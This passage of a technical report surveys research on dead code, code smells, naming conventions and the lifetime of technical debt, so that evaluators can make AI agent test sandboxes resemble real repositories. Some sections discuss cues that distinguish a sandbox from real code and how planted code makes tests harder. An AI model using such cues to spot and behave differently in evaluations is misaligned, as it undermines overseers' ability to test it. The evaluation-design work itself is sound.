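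Copies of code often diverge. Krinke studied five open-source systems and found that in roughly half of the changes to groups of clones, developers did not make the same change to every copy. If a sandbox's history covers several years, at least some of its clones should differ in small ways that a missed or deliberate change would explain.

### Kinds of dead code

Dead code takes several forms, and no single tool finds all of them. This invented module from a billing program contains four.

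```python
def send_reminder(customer):
    if settings.NEW_REMINDERS:
        return mailer.send("reminder_v2", customer)
        log.info("reminder sent")
    return mailer.send("reminder", customer)

def send_fax(customer):
    return fax.send(customer.fax_number)

# def send_letter(customer):
#     printer.queue("letter", customer)
```

- **Unreachable code** cannot run under any circumstances. The `log.info` line comes straight after a `return`, which ends the function.
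- **An unused function** would work if something called it, but nothing does. `send_fax` is one, provided that no other file uses it.
- **A commented-out block** is former code that a developer has turned into a comment. Python ignores `send_letter` completely.
- **An expired feature flag** is a switch that nobody needs any more. `NEW_REMINDERS` once let the team turn the new reminders on and off without changing the code. If the team has left it on for good, the last line of `send_reminder` never runs.

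Compilers and code editors can often point out the first two kinds, but they miss some patterns. *DCE-LLM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes language models trained to find and explain unused and unreachable code. The system reached an F1 score above 0.94, about 30% better than the general-purpose model GPT-4o. A commented-out block is easy for a person to recognise, but a parser normally discards it with the other comments. Code behind an expired flag is harder to recognise because it appears to be in use, and only the history of the flag's setting shows otherwise.

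### What static analysis and usage logs miss

A static detector starts from the program's entry points, such as its main function, follows every call it can find, and labels any function it never reaches as dead. *On the spread and evolution of dead methods in Java desktop applications* (Caivano, Cassieri and colleagues, 2023) used one such detector, DCF. In an earlier test, DCF had a precision of 84% and a recall of 87%, so about one in six of the methods it reported as dead was not.

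A dead code detector can mistake live code for dead code when a program uses reflection to choose a function by name while running. Libraries cause the same problem, because the code that calls their functions is in other people's programs. Dead code is especially difficult to detect in JavaScript. *JavaScript Dead Code Identification, Elimination, and Empirical Assessment* (Malavolta, Nirghin and colleagues, 2023) combines several analysis methods because none could find every call without restricting how developers write their code.

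The opposite error occurs when the code appears to allow a call that never happens. *A Multi-Study Investigation Into Dead Code* (Romano, Vendome and colleagues, 2020) describes an example in the drawing program LaTeXDraw. Its class for dots has two methods for rescaling a dot inside a group of shapes, and the code for groups calls those methods on every shape in the group. But the program never lets a user put a dot in a group, so the dot's versions never run. A detector that doesn't account for this rule may well count them as live.

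Usage logs avoid these problems by recording which code runs. In *How Much Does Unused Code Matter for Maintenance?* (2012), Eder, Junker and colleagues monitored a program at the reinsurance company Munich Re for more than two years. The program restarted daily, and their tool recorded each method only the first time it ran after a restart, to avoid slowing the program down.

A log can't distinguish useless code from code that nobody has needed yet. The methods that never ran at Munich Re included error handlers, which should be kept even if they are never needed. Others were required by an interface or written for future use. The log also counted a method as used even if it last ran in the first week of the period. *Is Static Analysis Able to Identify Unnecessary Source Code?* (Haas, Niedermayr and colleagues, 2019) defines unnecessary code as code that no stakeholder has an interest in.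 Neither a log nor static analysis can measure that interest directly.

### How common dead code is

Romano and colleagues ran a static detector on 35 open-source Java programs with graphical interfaces and found dead methods in 32 of them. On average, 15.9% of a program's methods were dead, and the median was 12.0%. Caivano and colleagues examined 23 Java desktop programs at 1,587 points in their histories and found that the share of dead methods varied widely between programs. A calculator averaged under 0.5%, while a program called bitbox averaged almost 37%.

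| Software | Dead or unused share | Method | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 Java programs | Median 12.0% of methods, mean 15.9% | Static | Romano and colleagues |
| 23 Java programs | 0.5% to 36.7% of methods, averaged over each program's history | Static | Caivano and colleagues |
| Munich Re's program | 25% of methods | Usage log | Eder and colleagues |

Few of the Java programs had more than 600 methods, while Munich Re's program grew to more than 21,000, so the Java programs are closer in size to a typical sandbox. In the average program that Caivano and colleagues studied, about 90% of the dead methods had been dead since they were written, so dead code does not come only from features that were removed.

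Romano and colleagues interviewed six software professionals, who gave several reasons for writing code that nothing uses. One had just added support for a manufacturer's next range of televisions, which the program would not need until the following year. Another kept unused methods for reading and changing a class's data because they might be useful later. The professionals also said that developers who have no time to remove dead code before a delivery date label it as dead in a comment. If they expect to need the code again, they may comment it out instead. Managers who take over software from another company advise against removing dead code, since a customer may ask why somebody broke a program that worked.

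### What dead code costs developers

In Munich Re's program, developers changed unused methods much less often than used ones, and only 7.6% of all modifications affected unused methods. Eder and colleagues concluded that 48% of those modifications were unnecessary, a figure that other researchers often repeat. It comes from asking one developer about 27 randomly chosen cases, a sample so small that the true share could be anywhere from about 30% to 65%. The code was unnecessary in nine cases, and in four more somebody had since deleted or moved it. Without those four, the share is 33%. Eder and colleagues calculated that unnecessary work made up 3.6% of all modifications, so they did not consider unused code a severe problem for this program. But some of the unused methods revealed bugs. One should have checked data before the program stored it, but nothing ever called it.

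Romano and colleagues also ran four experiments with a total of 83 students. Students understood unfamiliar programs significantly less well if the programs contained dead code. In the largest experiment, 47 students also changed a small program for selling coffee after becoming familiar with it. Dead code did not significantly affect their success or speed, but students edited dead code during 14 of the changes and failed to produce a correct solution in 10 of them.

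A dead function planted in a sandbox does not change the program's behaviour, because nothing calls it, but an agent may edit it by mistake and fail a task it would otherwise have completed. If the function's name resembles the task description, planting it makes the test harder as well as more realistic.

Unused code on a website also affects how it runs, because the visitor's browser has to download it. Malavolta and colleagues removed dead JavaScript from 30 mobile web apps, half of them versions of the same to-do list and half copies of well-known sites such as Wikipedia and YouTube. The apps then transferred less data and loaded slightly faster, but the energy savings were not statistically significant. The researchers also removed unused parts of outside libraries. A count of dead code that includes libraries will be far higher than one that covers only the team's own code.

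### Large clean-ups

Companies that have removed dead code have reported large amounts of it. Romano and colleagues cite a commercial web system written in PHP, where developers deleted 2,740 dead files, about 30% of one subsystem. In another industrial system, reviewers found that no current developer understood or had documented 30% to 50% of the code, and later learned that this code was dead.

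The software firm vogella describes a more recent case in *Dead code removal in Eclipse platform and PDE*. It removed 12,676 lines, including 126 classes, from three repositories of the programming tool Eclipse. The removed code included a complete "About" window that no part of the program opened. The full program still built without errors afterwards. vogella sells this service, which gives it a reason to publicise a good result. Companies are also more likely to write about a clean-up that found a lot of dead code, so these cases probably exaggerate how much a typical system contains.

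### What a sandbox builder can measure

An evaluator who wants a sandbox to resemble real code can measure several of these quantities in a few real repositories of similar size, language and purpose:

- the share of duplicated lines
- how many clones are exact copies and how many have later edits
- how many clones are within one file and how many are in different files
- the share of functions that nothing calls
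- the number of commented-out lines per thousand lines of code.

The evaluator should then run the same tools on the sandbox with the same settings. A free program such as jscpd, which finds copied blocks in more than 200 formats, will do for the first three. Published rates are a poor substitute, because a sandbox with 12% duplication at a 30-token minimum may show almost none at a 50-line minimum. The evaluator should also exclude `node_modules` and similar folders from both sides of the comparison, or outside libraries will outweigh the team's own code.

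The Java studies give a rough guide for unused functions. At the median rate, a sandbox with 200 methods would have about 24 dead ones, although three of the 35 programs had none. A sandbox has no users, so it can't reproduce production usage, but an agent can't observe that usage either unless the evaluator supplies logs.

Expired feature flags are the hardest to match because none of these studies counted them separately and a static detector will usually treat both branches as live. The evaluator can search the reference repositories for flags with the same value in every configuration file, but some of those may be emergency switches that the team still wants.

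## Code smells and inconsistent conventions in production code

Most code smells, unlike uncalled functions, are a matter of degree. A detector needs a length cut-off to label a method as too long, for example, and survey results depend heavily on such cut-offs. Even so, several surveys suggest that the worst smells are in a small share of files, and that some real projects have hardly any.

### From a smell to a number

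A detector starts with a metric, a number calculated from the source code. Cyclomatic complexity, a common metric, starts at 1 and rises by 1 at every point where the code can branch. This invented function sets the fee for a late payment.

```python
def late_fee(invoice, today):
    if invoice.paid or invoice.disputed:
        return 0
    days = (today - invoice.due).days
    if days <= 0:
        return 0
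    if days > 60 and invoice.customer.is_company:
        return 40
    return 5
```

The function has three `if` statements, so its cyclomatic complexity is 4. Some tools also add 1 for every `and` and `or`, which makes it 6. Two tools can therefore give the same function different scores, whatever threshold is chosen.

Detectors often combine several metrics. A God class is a large class that does much of a program's work itself and uses other classes mainly to hold data. *An Extensive Study on Smell-Aware Bug Localization* (2021) sets out Lanza and Marinescu's rule for finding one, which has three conditions:

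- The weighted method count (WMC), the total complexity of the class's methods, is at or above a threshold.
- Access to foreign data (ATFD), the number of other classes' attributes that the class uses, is at or above a threshold.
- Cohesion (TCC), roughly the share of its methods that work on the same data, is at or below a threshold.

Suppose the thresholds are 47, 6 and one third, and a billing program has these four classes.

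| Class | WMC | ATFD | TCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| `InvoiceManager` | 52 | 9 | 0.20 |
| `TaxCalculator` | 44 | 8 | 0.25 |
| `PdfLayout` | 61 | 2 | 0.15 |
| `Customer` | 12 | 0 | 0.60 |

Only `InvoiceManager` meets all three conditions. Lowering the first threshold from 47 to 40 would make `TaxCalculator` a God class too, doubling the count without any change to the code. `PdfLayout` is the most complex of the four but isn't a God class because it hardly uses other classes' data.

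A common threshold for WMC is 47. According to Sagenschneider (2026), in *Complexity concentration as a god-class and god-method detector*, Lanza and Marinescu derived their thresholds from 45 systems, and such constants are percentiles of whatever code the researchers studied. A God class is therefore a class that is extreme relative to those systems.

Sagenschneider also applied several rules for long or complex methods to the same 1,988 Java methods, which professional developers had already reviewed for another study. The reviewers had no fixed definition of a long method. Cognitive complexity, one of the metrics, resembles cyclomatic complexity but gives extra weight to nested code.

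| Rule | Methods flagged |
|---|---|
| At least 50 lines, cyclomatic complexity 14 and 5 levels of nesting | 4 |
| At least 200 possible paths through the method | 28 |
| Cyclomatic complexity of at least 14 | 47 |
| At least 50 lines | 68 |
| Cognitive complexity of at least 15 | 102 |
| Most reviewers considered it too long | 220 |

The reviewers agreed that 87% to 96% of the methods flagged by the four single-metric rules were too long, but those rules found only 12% to 40% of the methods that the reviewers considered too long. Developers evidently consider methods too long well before they reach 50 lines. The reviewers agreed with tools much less often about God classes. They saw a problem in only 31% of the classes flagged by PMD, a popular tool that uses Lanza and Marinescu's rule.

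*A Machine-learning Based Ensemble Method For Anti-patterns Detection* (2019) compares three other detectors, which define a God class differently. DECOR looks for a class that is associated with data-only classes and is also large, controls other classes or lacks cohesion. HIST looks for classes that developers keep changing along with others, without using the code's structure. JDeodorant looks for classes that developers could split by extracting a separate class. Palomba, Bavota and colleagues tried all three on a version of the database Cassandra in *On the Diffuseness and the Impact on Maintainability of Code Smells* (2018). DECOR found one of the eight God classes that the researchers had identified by hand, and HIST and JDeodorant found three each.

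A language model may judge God classes differently from a human. Sagenschneider and Claude Fable 5.1 separately read 40 classes without knowing which ones PMD had flagged, and put only 21 of them in the same category. They disagreed most about whether a class had a single responsibility. Of the classes PMD had flagged, the model rated 82% as having a single responsibility, while Sagenschneider rated 5% that way. With only one human reader, the comparison can't show who was right, but it suggests that a class planted as an obvious God class might look ordinary to a model.

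### Rule-based tools and their mistakes

Static analysis tools apply hundreds of such rules. Pylint checks Python code for likely errors, awkward structure and departures from convention. One of its rules reports every FIXME or TODO comment, so a count of Pylint warnings includes some self-admitted debt. PMD is similar but mainly for Java. SonarQube covers many languages and estimates how long each problem would take to fix. It calls any maintainability warning a "code smell", though most of these warnings have little to do with Fowler and Beck's list.

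In *A Critical Comparison on Six Static Analysis Tools*, Lenarduzzi, Lujan and colleagues (2021) ran PMD, SonarQube and four other tools at their default settings on 47 Java projects. Two researchers then checked a random sample of 367 to 384 warnings from each tool to estimate its precision.

| Tool | Warnings in 47 projects | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Checkstyle | 9,686,813 | 86% |
| PMD | 3,380,493 | 52% |
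| SonarQube | 418,433 | 18% |
| FindBugs | 33,704 | 57% |
| Better Code Hub | 27,888 | 29% |
| Coverity Scan | 7,431 | 37% |

Checkstyle scored high because it checks simple things, such as whether a line is indented correctly. PMD was often wrong about names. One of its rules requires the name of every abstract class to contain "Abstract", for example, but some projects had explicitly chosen another convention. The tools also rarely flagged the same code, partly because they check for different things. FindBugs and PMD agreed most, with an overlap of about 9% of possible cases.

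Python is harder to analyse because many facts about a program, such as the type of a variable, are determined only when it runs. *The Prevalence of Code Smells in Machine Learning projects* (2021) reports that Pylint often wrongly flagged imports, even of well-known libraries such as PyTorch. In January 2021, Pylint's issue tracker contained 165 open and 501 closed reports of false positives.

A raw warning count therefore describes a codebase poorly. As with clones, running the same tool on real repositories gives a fairer comparison, but the tool doesn't always make the same mistakes on both. For example, if the sandbox imports libraries that aren't installed, Pylint will report errors there that it wouldn't report in a working copy of a real project.

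### How common smells are in mature projects

Palomba and colleagues reduced these errors by combining a tool with human judgment. They studied 395 releases of 30 open-source Java systems, from 400 to 868,000 lines long. Their own detector used deliberately loose rules, such as flagging every method longer than the system's average. Two of the researchers then examined each candidate and threw out the false alarms. This left 17,350 instances of 13 kinds of smell. The table shows the four most widespread smells, the three least widespread, and the God class.

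| Smell | Meaning | Releases affected | Average number in affected releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long Method | A method with too many lines | 84% | 44 |
| Spaghetti Code | A class of long, entangled methods | 83% | 12 |
| Speculative Generality | An abstract class that hardly anything uses | 80% | 11 |
| Class Data Should Be Private | A class that exposes its data to others | 76% | 12 |
| God Class | A class that does too much | 65% | 5 |
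| Lazy Class | A class that does too little | 47% | 5 |
| Middle Man | A class that passes most work to others | 30% | 2 |
| Message Chain | A long chain of calls from object to object | 13% | 2 |

Successive releases of a system share most of their code, so 84% of releases isn't the same as 84% of independent projects. The paper's average density of 28 long methods per thousand lines also doesn't fit its own counts. The release with the most long methods, a version of the database Derby, had 212 in more than 550,000 lines, or about 0.4 per thousand.

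Long methods often have an understandable cause. Many of the long methods in Derby were in the code that interprets database queries, and those averaged 259 lines. The researchers suspected that such code is hard to write concisely. A long method in a parser is therefore more believable than a long method that formats a date.

The number of God classes and long methods rose strongly with a system's size. The three smallest systems, none over 11,000 lines, had no smells in any release. Many sandboxes are about that size or smaller, so a sandbox without a God class or a Message Chain is not unusual.

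Size may matter less for the number of smells per thousand lines. For *Comparing ML-Specific and General Python Code Smells Across Project Characteristics*, Agh, Cimendag and Wagner (2026) ran Pylint on 279 machine-learning projects and found no link between the density of general Python smells and a project's size, age, number of contributors or subject. The two results are compatible, since a project twice as long can have twice as many smells at the same density. But Pylint also counts many minor problems, such as unused variables, that even a tiny project can have.

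### Smells cluster in a minority of files

Most files in a typical repository are short and simple, but a few are long and complex. Sagenschneider's data include 60,363 Java files from 84 repositories. PMD found a God class in 3,115 of them, or 5%. About 9% contained a method with a cognitive complexity of 15 or more, PMD's threshold for excessive complexity. Nearly nine in ten files had no God class and no method that was extreme for its repository. Half of those files had 27 lines or fewer.

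The best figures for company code come from *Code Red* (Tornhill and Borg, 2022), which analysed 30,737 files from 39 proprietary codebases in industries such as retail and construction. It rated each file using Code Health, a score from 1 to 10 that takes account of smells such as God classes and duplicated code. About 89% of the files were "healthy" (a score of at least 8), 10% were in the "warning" range, and 1% were in the "alert" range (below 4). That averages about nine alert files per codebase, out of nearly 800.

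Tornhill worked for CodeScene, which owns the metric and sells the tool that calculates it. CodeScene's staff chose the cut-offs, its customers supplied the code, and the paper doesn't disclose how the researchers selected those customers. The paper's main finding, that alert files had 15 times as many reported defects as healthy ones, is a good argument for buying the tool. The company has less to gain from the 89% figure, but that figure depends on the same cut-offs. Customers who pay to monitor code quality may have tidier code than other firms, or they may have bought the tool because their code was messy.

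Smells look much less concentrated when a tool counts minor ones. *PyExamine A Comprehensive, UnOpinionated Smell Detection Tool for Python* (2025) reports at least one smell in 50.9% of 66,352 modules from 183 Python projects. The distribution was still uneven, since those modules averaged 34 smells each and the rest had none. A reader learns almost nothing from the fact that a whole project has at least one warning. *Research Artifacts in Software Engineering Publications* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports smell warnings, mainly about conventions, in over 96% of the projects that researchers had published with their papers. These projects are research code, not production code, but few projects of any kind would have no warnings.

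A sandbox with one mild smell in every file would therefore have the wrong distribution of smells even if the total were right. At PMD's rate, a Java sandbox with 40 files would have many short, plain files and about two God classes, though a project that small could easily have none.

An agent is also more likely to encounter files with code smells than these shares suggest. In Palomba and colleagues' data, classes with smells had a median of 32 changes between releases, compared with 12 for other classes. Large classes tend to have more smells and more changes, but the difference remained among classes of similar size. If a test imitates an ordinary change request, the agent should often have to edit one of the messier files.

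### Measuring a project's conventions

Consistency is easiest to measure when a convention has only a few options. Most Python programmers write function names as `send_reminder`, but some prefer `sendReminder`. If 184 of a project's 200 functions use the first style, its function naming is 92% consistent. The percentage doesn't show whether the 16 exceptions are all in one old module or spread across the project. Those two patterns would suggest different histories.

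Many habits are too subtle to capture in a list of options. In 2012, Hindle and colleagues offered a more general measure and used it to show that code is even more repetitive than English. They used a simple language model that learns from examples which token usually follows the previous few. If the model assigns probability *p* to a token, the token's surprise is −log₂ *p* bits. A lower average over a file means the file is more predictable.

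Suppose that 15 out of 16 loops over an invoice name the current entry `line`, and the other names it `item`. A model trained on this code would assign a surprisal of 0.09 bits to `line` and 4 bits to `item`. A file with many such exceptions will have a higher average surprisal than neighbouring files. Hindle and colleagues also found that a model predicted a project's code better if it had been trained on the same project than on others. Coding habits therefore differ between projects, although some of the difference in predictability comes from the projects' subject matter.

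Allamanis and colleagues used this idea in 2014 to build a tool that learns a project's conventions from its code. The tool tries other names or layouts at a given point and suggests a change if one fits the rest of the project much better. It can learn unwritten conventions, and it won't flag an unusual style that the whole team follows.

One drawback of using predictability to measure tidiness is that duplicated code is extremely predictable. A project full of copied functions may score as very consistent, while a carefully written file on a new subject looks like an exception.

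### How far projects depart from their own style

A large number of style warnings doesn't necessarily mean that code is inconsistent. Checkstyle reported almost 4 million indentation problems in the 47 projects Lenarduzzi and colleagues studied, but it was using ready-made rules from Google and Sun. Google's Java style indents code by two spaces, so a project that always uses four will break the rule on almost every indented line, even though its indentation is consistent.

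Agh and colleagues discarded 4.2 million Pylint messages about imports, style and missing documentation in Python code, or about 235 for every thousand lines. Some of these messages were wrong, and others may reflect a different convention. *A large-scale comparative analysis of Coding Standard conformance in Open-Source Data Science* (Simmons, Barnett and colleagues, 2020) compared 1,048 data-science projects with 1,099 other Python projects and found that the two groups name variables differently. Data scientists often call a table of input data `X`, as statisticians do, although Python's official style guide, PEP 8, specifies lower-case names.

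Allamanis and colleagues provide better evidence that projects break their own rules. They found that about a third of code reviews included comments on conventions, which suggests that developers often get them wrong at first. Some inconsistencies also survive review. The researchers sent five open-source projects 18 sets of corrections suggested by their tool, and the maintainers accepted 14. This confirms that the projects contained inconsistencies worth fixing, but it doesn't give a rate of inconsistency that an evaluator could copy.

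Naming in Python's standard library is inconsistent partly because some modules follow the style of the Java tools that inspired them, with names like `assertEqual` in `unittest` and `getLogger` in `logging`. The maintainers can't easily change these names because other people's programs depend on them. When the maintainers added `current_thread` to the `threading` module, they kept the older `currentThread` working for more than a decade. PEP 8 says the library's names will never be fully consistent.

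Ordinary projects have similar reasons to mix styles. A developer who joins from another team may bring different habits, particularly if nobody reviews the code closely. A team may adopt a new way of handling errors and convert only the files it is working on, leaving the old style in the rest. Data from a web page may arrive with names like `customerId`, and Python developers may keep them to avoid translating every field.

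In all these cases, the exceptions come from a particular author, period, module or outside system, and code from the same source tends to share the same style. Randomly renaming 8% of a sandbox's functions would match the percentage in the earlier example, but the exceptions would have no plausible cause.

### Real projects that are tidy

Many teams use a formatter, such as Black for Python or gofmt for Go, to rewrite the layout of their code in a fixed style. If a team runs one on every change, the spacing and line breaks will be uniform however many people wrote the code. Teams can also use a linter, a tool such as Pylint that checks for style problems and likely mistakes, and reject any change that triggers a warning. Perfect formatting is therefore very weak evidence that code is artificial.

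Formatters don't choose names, split up long methods or remove duplicated logic, so it's natural for formatted code to have a uniform layout but an untidy structure. Linters can check more than layout, but the evidence that automatic checks keep code free of smells is mixed. Agh and colleagues found no link between general smells and the use of automated builds and tests, although only 35 of their 279 projects lacked them. They also cite Giordano and colleagues, who studied 566 machine-learning projects and found significantly fewer smells in those that followed good engineering practices.

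Some real projects also have a tidy structure. *Evaluating Maintainability Prejudices with a Large-Scale Study of Open-Source Projects* (2018) reports low median values for duplicated code and nesting, and concludes that open-source developers rarely struggle with either. However, in the study's C, C++, C# and Java projects, 72% of the classes, functions and other elements meant for use by outside code had no documentation. A sandbox with a careful description above every function would therefore be more unusual than one with short methods.

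Strict tools also leave traces in a repository. It usually contains the linter's configuration file, and often comments that switch off a rule for a single line. If the team adopted a formatter late, the history may contain one commit that reformatted hundreds of files. These traces help explain why a repository is tidy, but some may be missing because the team keeps its settings elsewhere or has used the tools from the start.

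One missing smell is only limited evidence that code comes from a sandbox. In Sagenschneider's sample, PMD found no God class in 22% of the Java repositories. Even if every sandbox lacked one, its absence would be only about 4.5 times as likely in a sandbox as in a real repository (1 ÷ 0.22). The sample excluded repositories with fewer than 15 source files or 50 functions, where God classes are probably rarer, so the ratio should be closer to 1 for a small sandbox. Several missing smells would be stronger evidence, but one can't multiply their ratios, because a careful team is likely to avoid many smells at once.

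## How debt enters, lasts and disappears

A codebase's version history shows when each TODO, clone and smell appeared and what happened to it later. Many smells are already in a file when a developer first adds it, rather than building up over years of patching, and most of them stay. TODO comments disappear more readily, though often only because somebody deleted the code around them.

### Following one item through the history

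A project's version history gives the date and author of every commit. To measure how long a TODO lasts, a researcher finds the commit that introduced it, follows the comment through later commits, and records which commit removed it or that it was still there in the last version.

The hardest part of measuring how long a TODO comment lasts is following it through changes to the code. Suppose a developer writes "TODO: handle refunds" on day 0. On day 90 a colleague renames the file, on day 200 somebody changes the comment to "TODO: handle refunds and credit notes", and on day 700 the team deletes it. A program that looks for the same text in the same file would record three comments, which lasted 90, 110 and 500 days, instead of one that lasted 700.

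*Was Self-Admitted Technical Debt Removal a real Removal?* (Zampetti, Serebrenik and Di Penta, 2018) started with 1,983 apparent removals of debt comments in or just above methods in five Java projects. The data came from *An Empirical Study On the Removal of Self-Admitted Technical Debt* (Maldonado, Abdalkareem and colleagues, 2017). In 224 cases the developer had only reworded the comment, and in another 68 the comment had moved or its file had been renamed, so about 15% of the apparent removals were not real. The true share may be higher, because the researchers identified rewordings with Potdar and Shihab's list of phrases, which is incomplete.

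Ordinary lines of code are even harder to track. In *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code*, Gurov (2026) recorded 32.5 million new or rewritten lines in 120 TypeScript repositories. For each line that a commit deleted, Gurov's program searched for an exact match in the same file, then for one elsewhere in the repository, and finally for a line with similar words and characters. This search raised the estimated median lifespan of a line from 1.3 years to 3.0. Manual checks suggest that the program almost never reports a false deletion but misses about a quarter of the real ones, so 3.0 years may be somewhat too long.

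Gurov did not record comments, so neither figure applies to TODOs. But a TODO usually moves with the code around it, so a study that loses track of the code will probably lose the comment too. Gurov also reviewed 22 published lifetime studies with the help of an AI model, and only nine fully explained how they followed items through renames and moves.

A smell is a property of a whole class or method, so it has no specific text that researchers can trace through a project's history. Tufano, Palomba and colleagues (2017), in *When and Why Your Code Starts to Smell Bad*, therefore ran a smell detector on the histories of 200 open-source Java projects, which contained nearly 580,000 commits. They rechecked only the files that each commit had changed, but the analysis still took eight weeks on a server with 28 processor cores. They counted a smell as introduced by the commit after which the detector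 first reported it, and as removed by the commit after which the detector stopped reporting it. These dates depend on the detector's thresholds, so a God class may count as removed when somebody deletes one method and the class falls just below the cut-off.

### Many smells arrive with the file

Tufano and colleagues studied five smells, including God classes, overly complex classes and classes that expose their data to others. For each smell, they counted how many commits developers had made to the file before the smell appeared. The median was zero for every smell in Android apps, Apache projects and Eclipse projects, except for God classes in Android apps (three commits) and complex classes in Eclipse projects (one commit).

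A median of zero means that at least half of these smells were present in the file's first commit. A repository looks the same whether a developer wrote them in one go or spent a week adding one shortcut after another to a new class before first committing it.

*PHP code smells in web apps* (2021) reports that Chatzigeorgiou and Manakos also found that a significant percentage of smells had been present since the class or method was created. Dead code seems to be similar, since most dead methods in the average program Caivano and colleagues studied had never been used.

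The remaining smells accumulate, often quickly. In the Apache projects, files that later became God classes grew by an average of 92 lines per commit, compared with 0.4 lines for files that stayed free of the smell. A class in the Android app Aard, an offline reader for Wikipedia, became too complex after developers added features over 50 commits. In Apache Jena, even a single bug fix to the login checks affected 10 of a class's 34 methods and raised the class's total complexity from 29 to 73.

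A believable repository history can contain both a messy class that somebody added in one afternoon and one that got messier with each new feature. A history in which every smell built up slowly would be less typical.

### What developers were doing at the time

In Tufano and colleagues' data, 60% to 66% of the commits that introduced a smell improved an existing feature, depending on the type of smell. Bug fixes accounted for 6% to 16%. Refactoring, which should reduce smells, accounted for 4% to 11%. In one case, a developer split up a class in Apache jclouds and left one of the new classes with a single method, which the detector reported as a different smell.

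The evidence that deadlines lead developers to introduce smells is weaker than it first appears. For each smell, at least 94% of the commits that introduced it came in the month before a major release. But developers also commit more often before a release, and if a project has a major release every month or two, most of its commits will fall in that period anyway. The finding that busy developers introduce most smells has a similar weakness. Tufano and colleagues classed developers' workload as high if they made more commits that month than three quarters of the team, and such developers make a large share of all commits.

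Results for admitted debt also conflict. Potdar and Shihab found no correlation between time pressure and the amount of self-admitted technical debt, according to *FIXME* (2022), a study of debt in code that accesses databases. But in a survey by Xavier and colleagues with 30 responses, developers said they had taken on about 45% of the debt to ship earlier. Deadlines are a plausible cause of debt, but the evidence doesn't support a history that attributes every shortcut to one.

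Inexperience explains little of the debt. Only 3% to 15% of the commits that introduced a smell were among the developer's first three in the project, and Potdar and Shihab found that more experienced developers wrote most of the debt comments. A sandbox history in which a new employee wrote all the messy code would be unrealistic.

### Items that are still there at the end

To estimate how long debt usually lasts, a researcher must decide how to treat items that have not yet disappeared. Here are five invented TODOs from a project whose recorded history ends today.

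| TODO | What happened | Days observed |
|---|---|---|
| A | Removed | 10 |
| B | Still there, written recently | 20 |
| C | Removed | 40 |
| D | Removed | 400 |
| E | Still there | 1,500 |

If the researcher counts only the removed comments, the lifetimes are 10, 40 and 400 days, with a median of 40. Adding the current ages of B and E as if they were complete lifetimes still gives a median of 40. Both calculations are wrong, because B will last longer than 20 days and E has already outlasted every other comment.

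Survival analysis treats B and E as "censored", meaning that their full lifetimes are unknown but at least as long as the time observed. The usual method, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, calculates the share of items that survive beyond a time *t* as

S(*t*) = (1 − *d*₁/*n*₁) × (1 − *d*₂/*n*₂) × …

with one factor for each time up to *t* at which something disappeared. Here *d* is the number of items that disappeared at that time and *n* is the number still under observation just before it.

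A is one of five comments under observation when it disappears on day 10, so estimated survival falls to 4/5, or 80%. B counts until day 20 and then drops out. Only C, D and E are left by day 40, so removing C lowers the estimate to 80% × 2/3, or 53%. On day 400 one of the last two disappears, and the estimate falls to 27%. This is the first time it is below 50%, so the estimated median lifetime is 400 days, ten times the first answer. Five comments are too few for a reliable estimate, but the first method also gives lifetimes that are too short in large samples.

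Tufano and colleagues show how large the effect can be in real projects.

| Measure | Android | Apache | Eclipse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smells never removed | 83% | 87% | 74% |
| Median lifetime of removed smells | 40 days | 101 days | 135 days |
| Median age of remaining smells | 945 days | 1,570 days | 2,799 days |

More than half of code smells last over 1,000 days, according to survival estimates that include the smells still in the code. The second row shows lifetimes of only a few months because it leaves those smells out. *On the Prevalence, Evolution, and Impact of Code Smells in Simulation Modelling* (2024) reports longer median survival times of 3,513 days in simulation software and 2,698 days in other systems.

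In Xavier and colleagues' data, issues in which developers recorded technical debt took a median of 16.7 days to close, compared with 4.0 days for other issues. But the researchers chose only debt issues that were already closed, so the median doesn't cover those that stay open for years.

Survival also depends on the smell and on how active the project is. *Android Code Smells* (2020) reports that developers eventually removed 79% of the smells it tracked, far more than the 17% in Tufano and colleagues' Android apps, though the two studies covered different apps and kinds of smell. Earlier work by the *Android Code Smells* team found that Android smells can remain for years, yet 75% disappear within 34 commits. A smell can therefore last for years in an abandoned app because developers rarely change the code.

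### How debt disappears

Code smells rarely disappear through refactoring, although it is the standard remedy. Tufano and colleagues read 979 commits that had removed smells. Among those they could classify, 40% deleted the affected code, 33% substantially rewrote it and only 9% refactored it. In another 15%, a developer added code that happened to stop the detector from flagging the class.

Developers remove debt comments more often than smells. Potdar and Shihab found that between 26.3% and 63.5% of admitted debt eventually disappeared. *An Exploratory Study on the Introduction and Removal of Different Types* (2021) reports an average of 74.4% in Maldonado and colleagues' five projects. The person who removed a comment had usually written it. A comment may therefore be more likely to stay once its author has left, although the study does not test this.

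The median lifetime of debt comments was between about 18 and 172 days, depending on the project, and the mean was between 82 and 613 days. This gap indicates that many comments disappear quickly and a few last very long. Some debt had survived for more than ten years.

The table below gives removal rates from Zampetti and colleagues' version of the data, which excludes duplicates and inconsistent entries. The last four columns leave out false alarms the researchers identified and group the remaining removals by what happened to the surrounding code.

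| Project | Comments removed | Whole class deleted | Method deleted | Method unchanged | Method changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camel | 68% | 9% | 16% | 17% | 57% |
| Gerrit | 59% | 20% | 13% | 4% | 63% |
| Hadoop | 31% | 27% | 16% | 5% | 51% |
| Log4j | 85% | 46% | 14% | 2% | 38% |
| Tomcat | 74% | 49% | 11% | 7% | 33% |

In this version, 60% of all comments disappeared, or about 52% excluding false alarms. In Hadoop, more than two thirds remained at the end, so a median of 172 days or less can hardly describe all of its comments, only those that developers removed.

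Zampetti and colleagues conclude that 20% to 50% of the removals happened by accident when a developer deleted the whole class or method. Their counts give a slightly higher range, from 26% in Camel to 60% in Log4j. But a few of these deletions were deliberate repairs. One comment in Camel suggested replacing some lookup methods, and it disappeared when a developer removed the method in question.

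In about 10% of the removals, the developer deleted the comment without changing the method. Sometimes the developer had decided to live with the debt. A Tomcat developer explained that a requested feature was possible but would make the code "messy", and a Gerrit developer decided that the existing sort order was reasonable after all. Together with the deleted classes and methods, these cases make up 54% of the removals. Similarly, Maipradit and colleagues read a sample from the same original data and found that 58% of the removals did not fix the problem.

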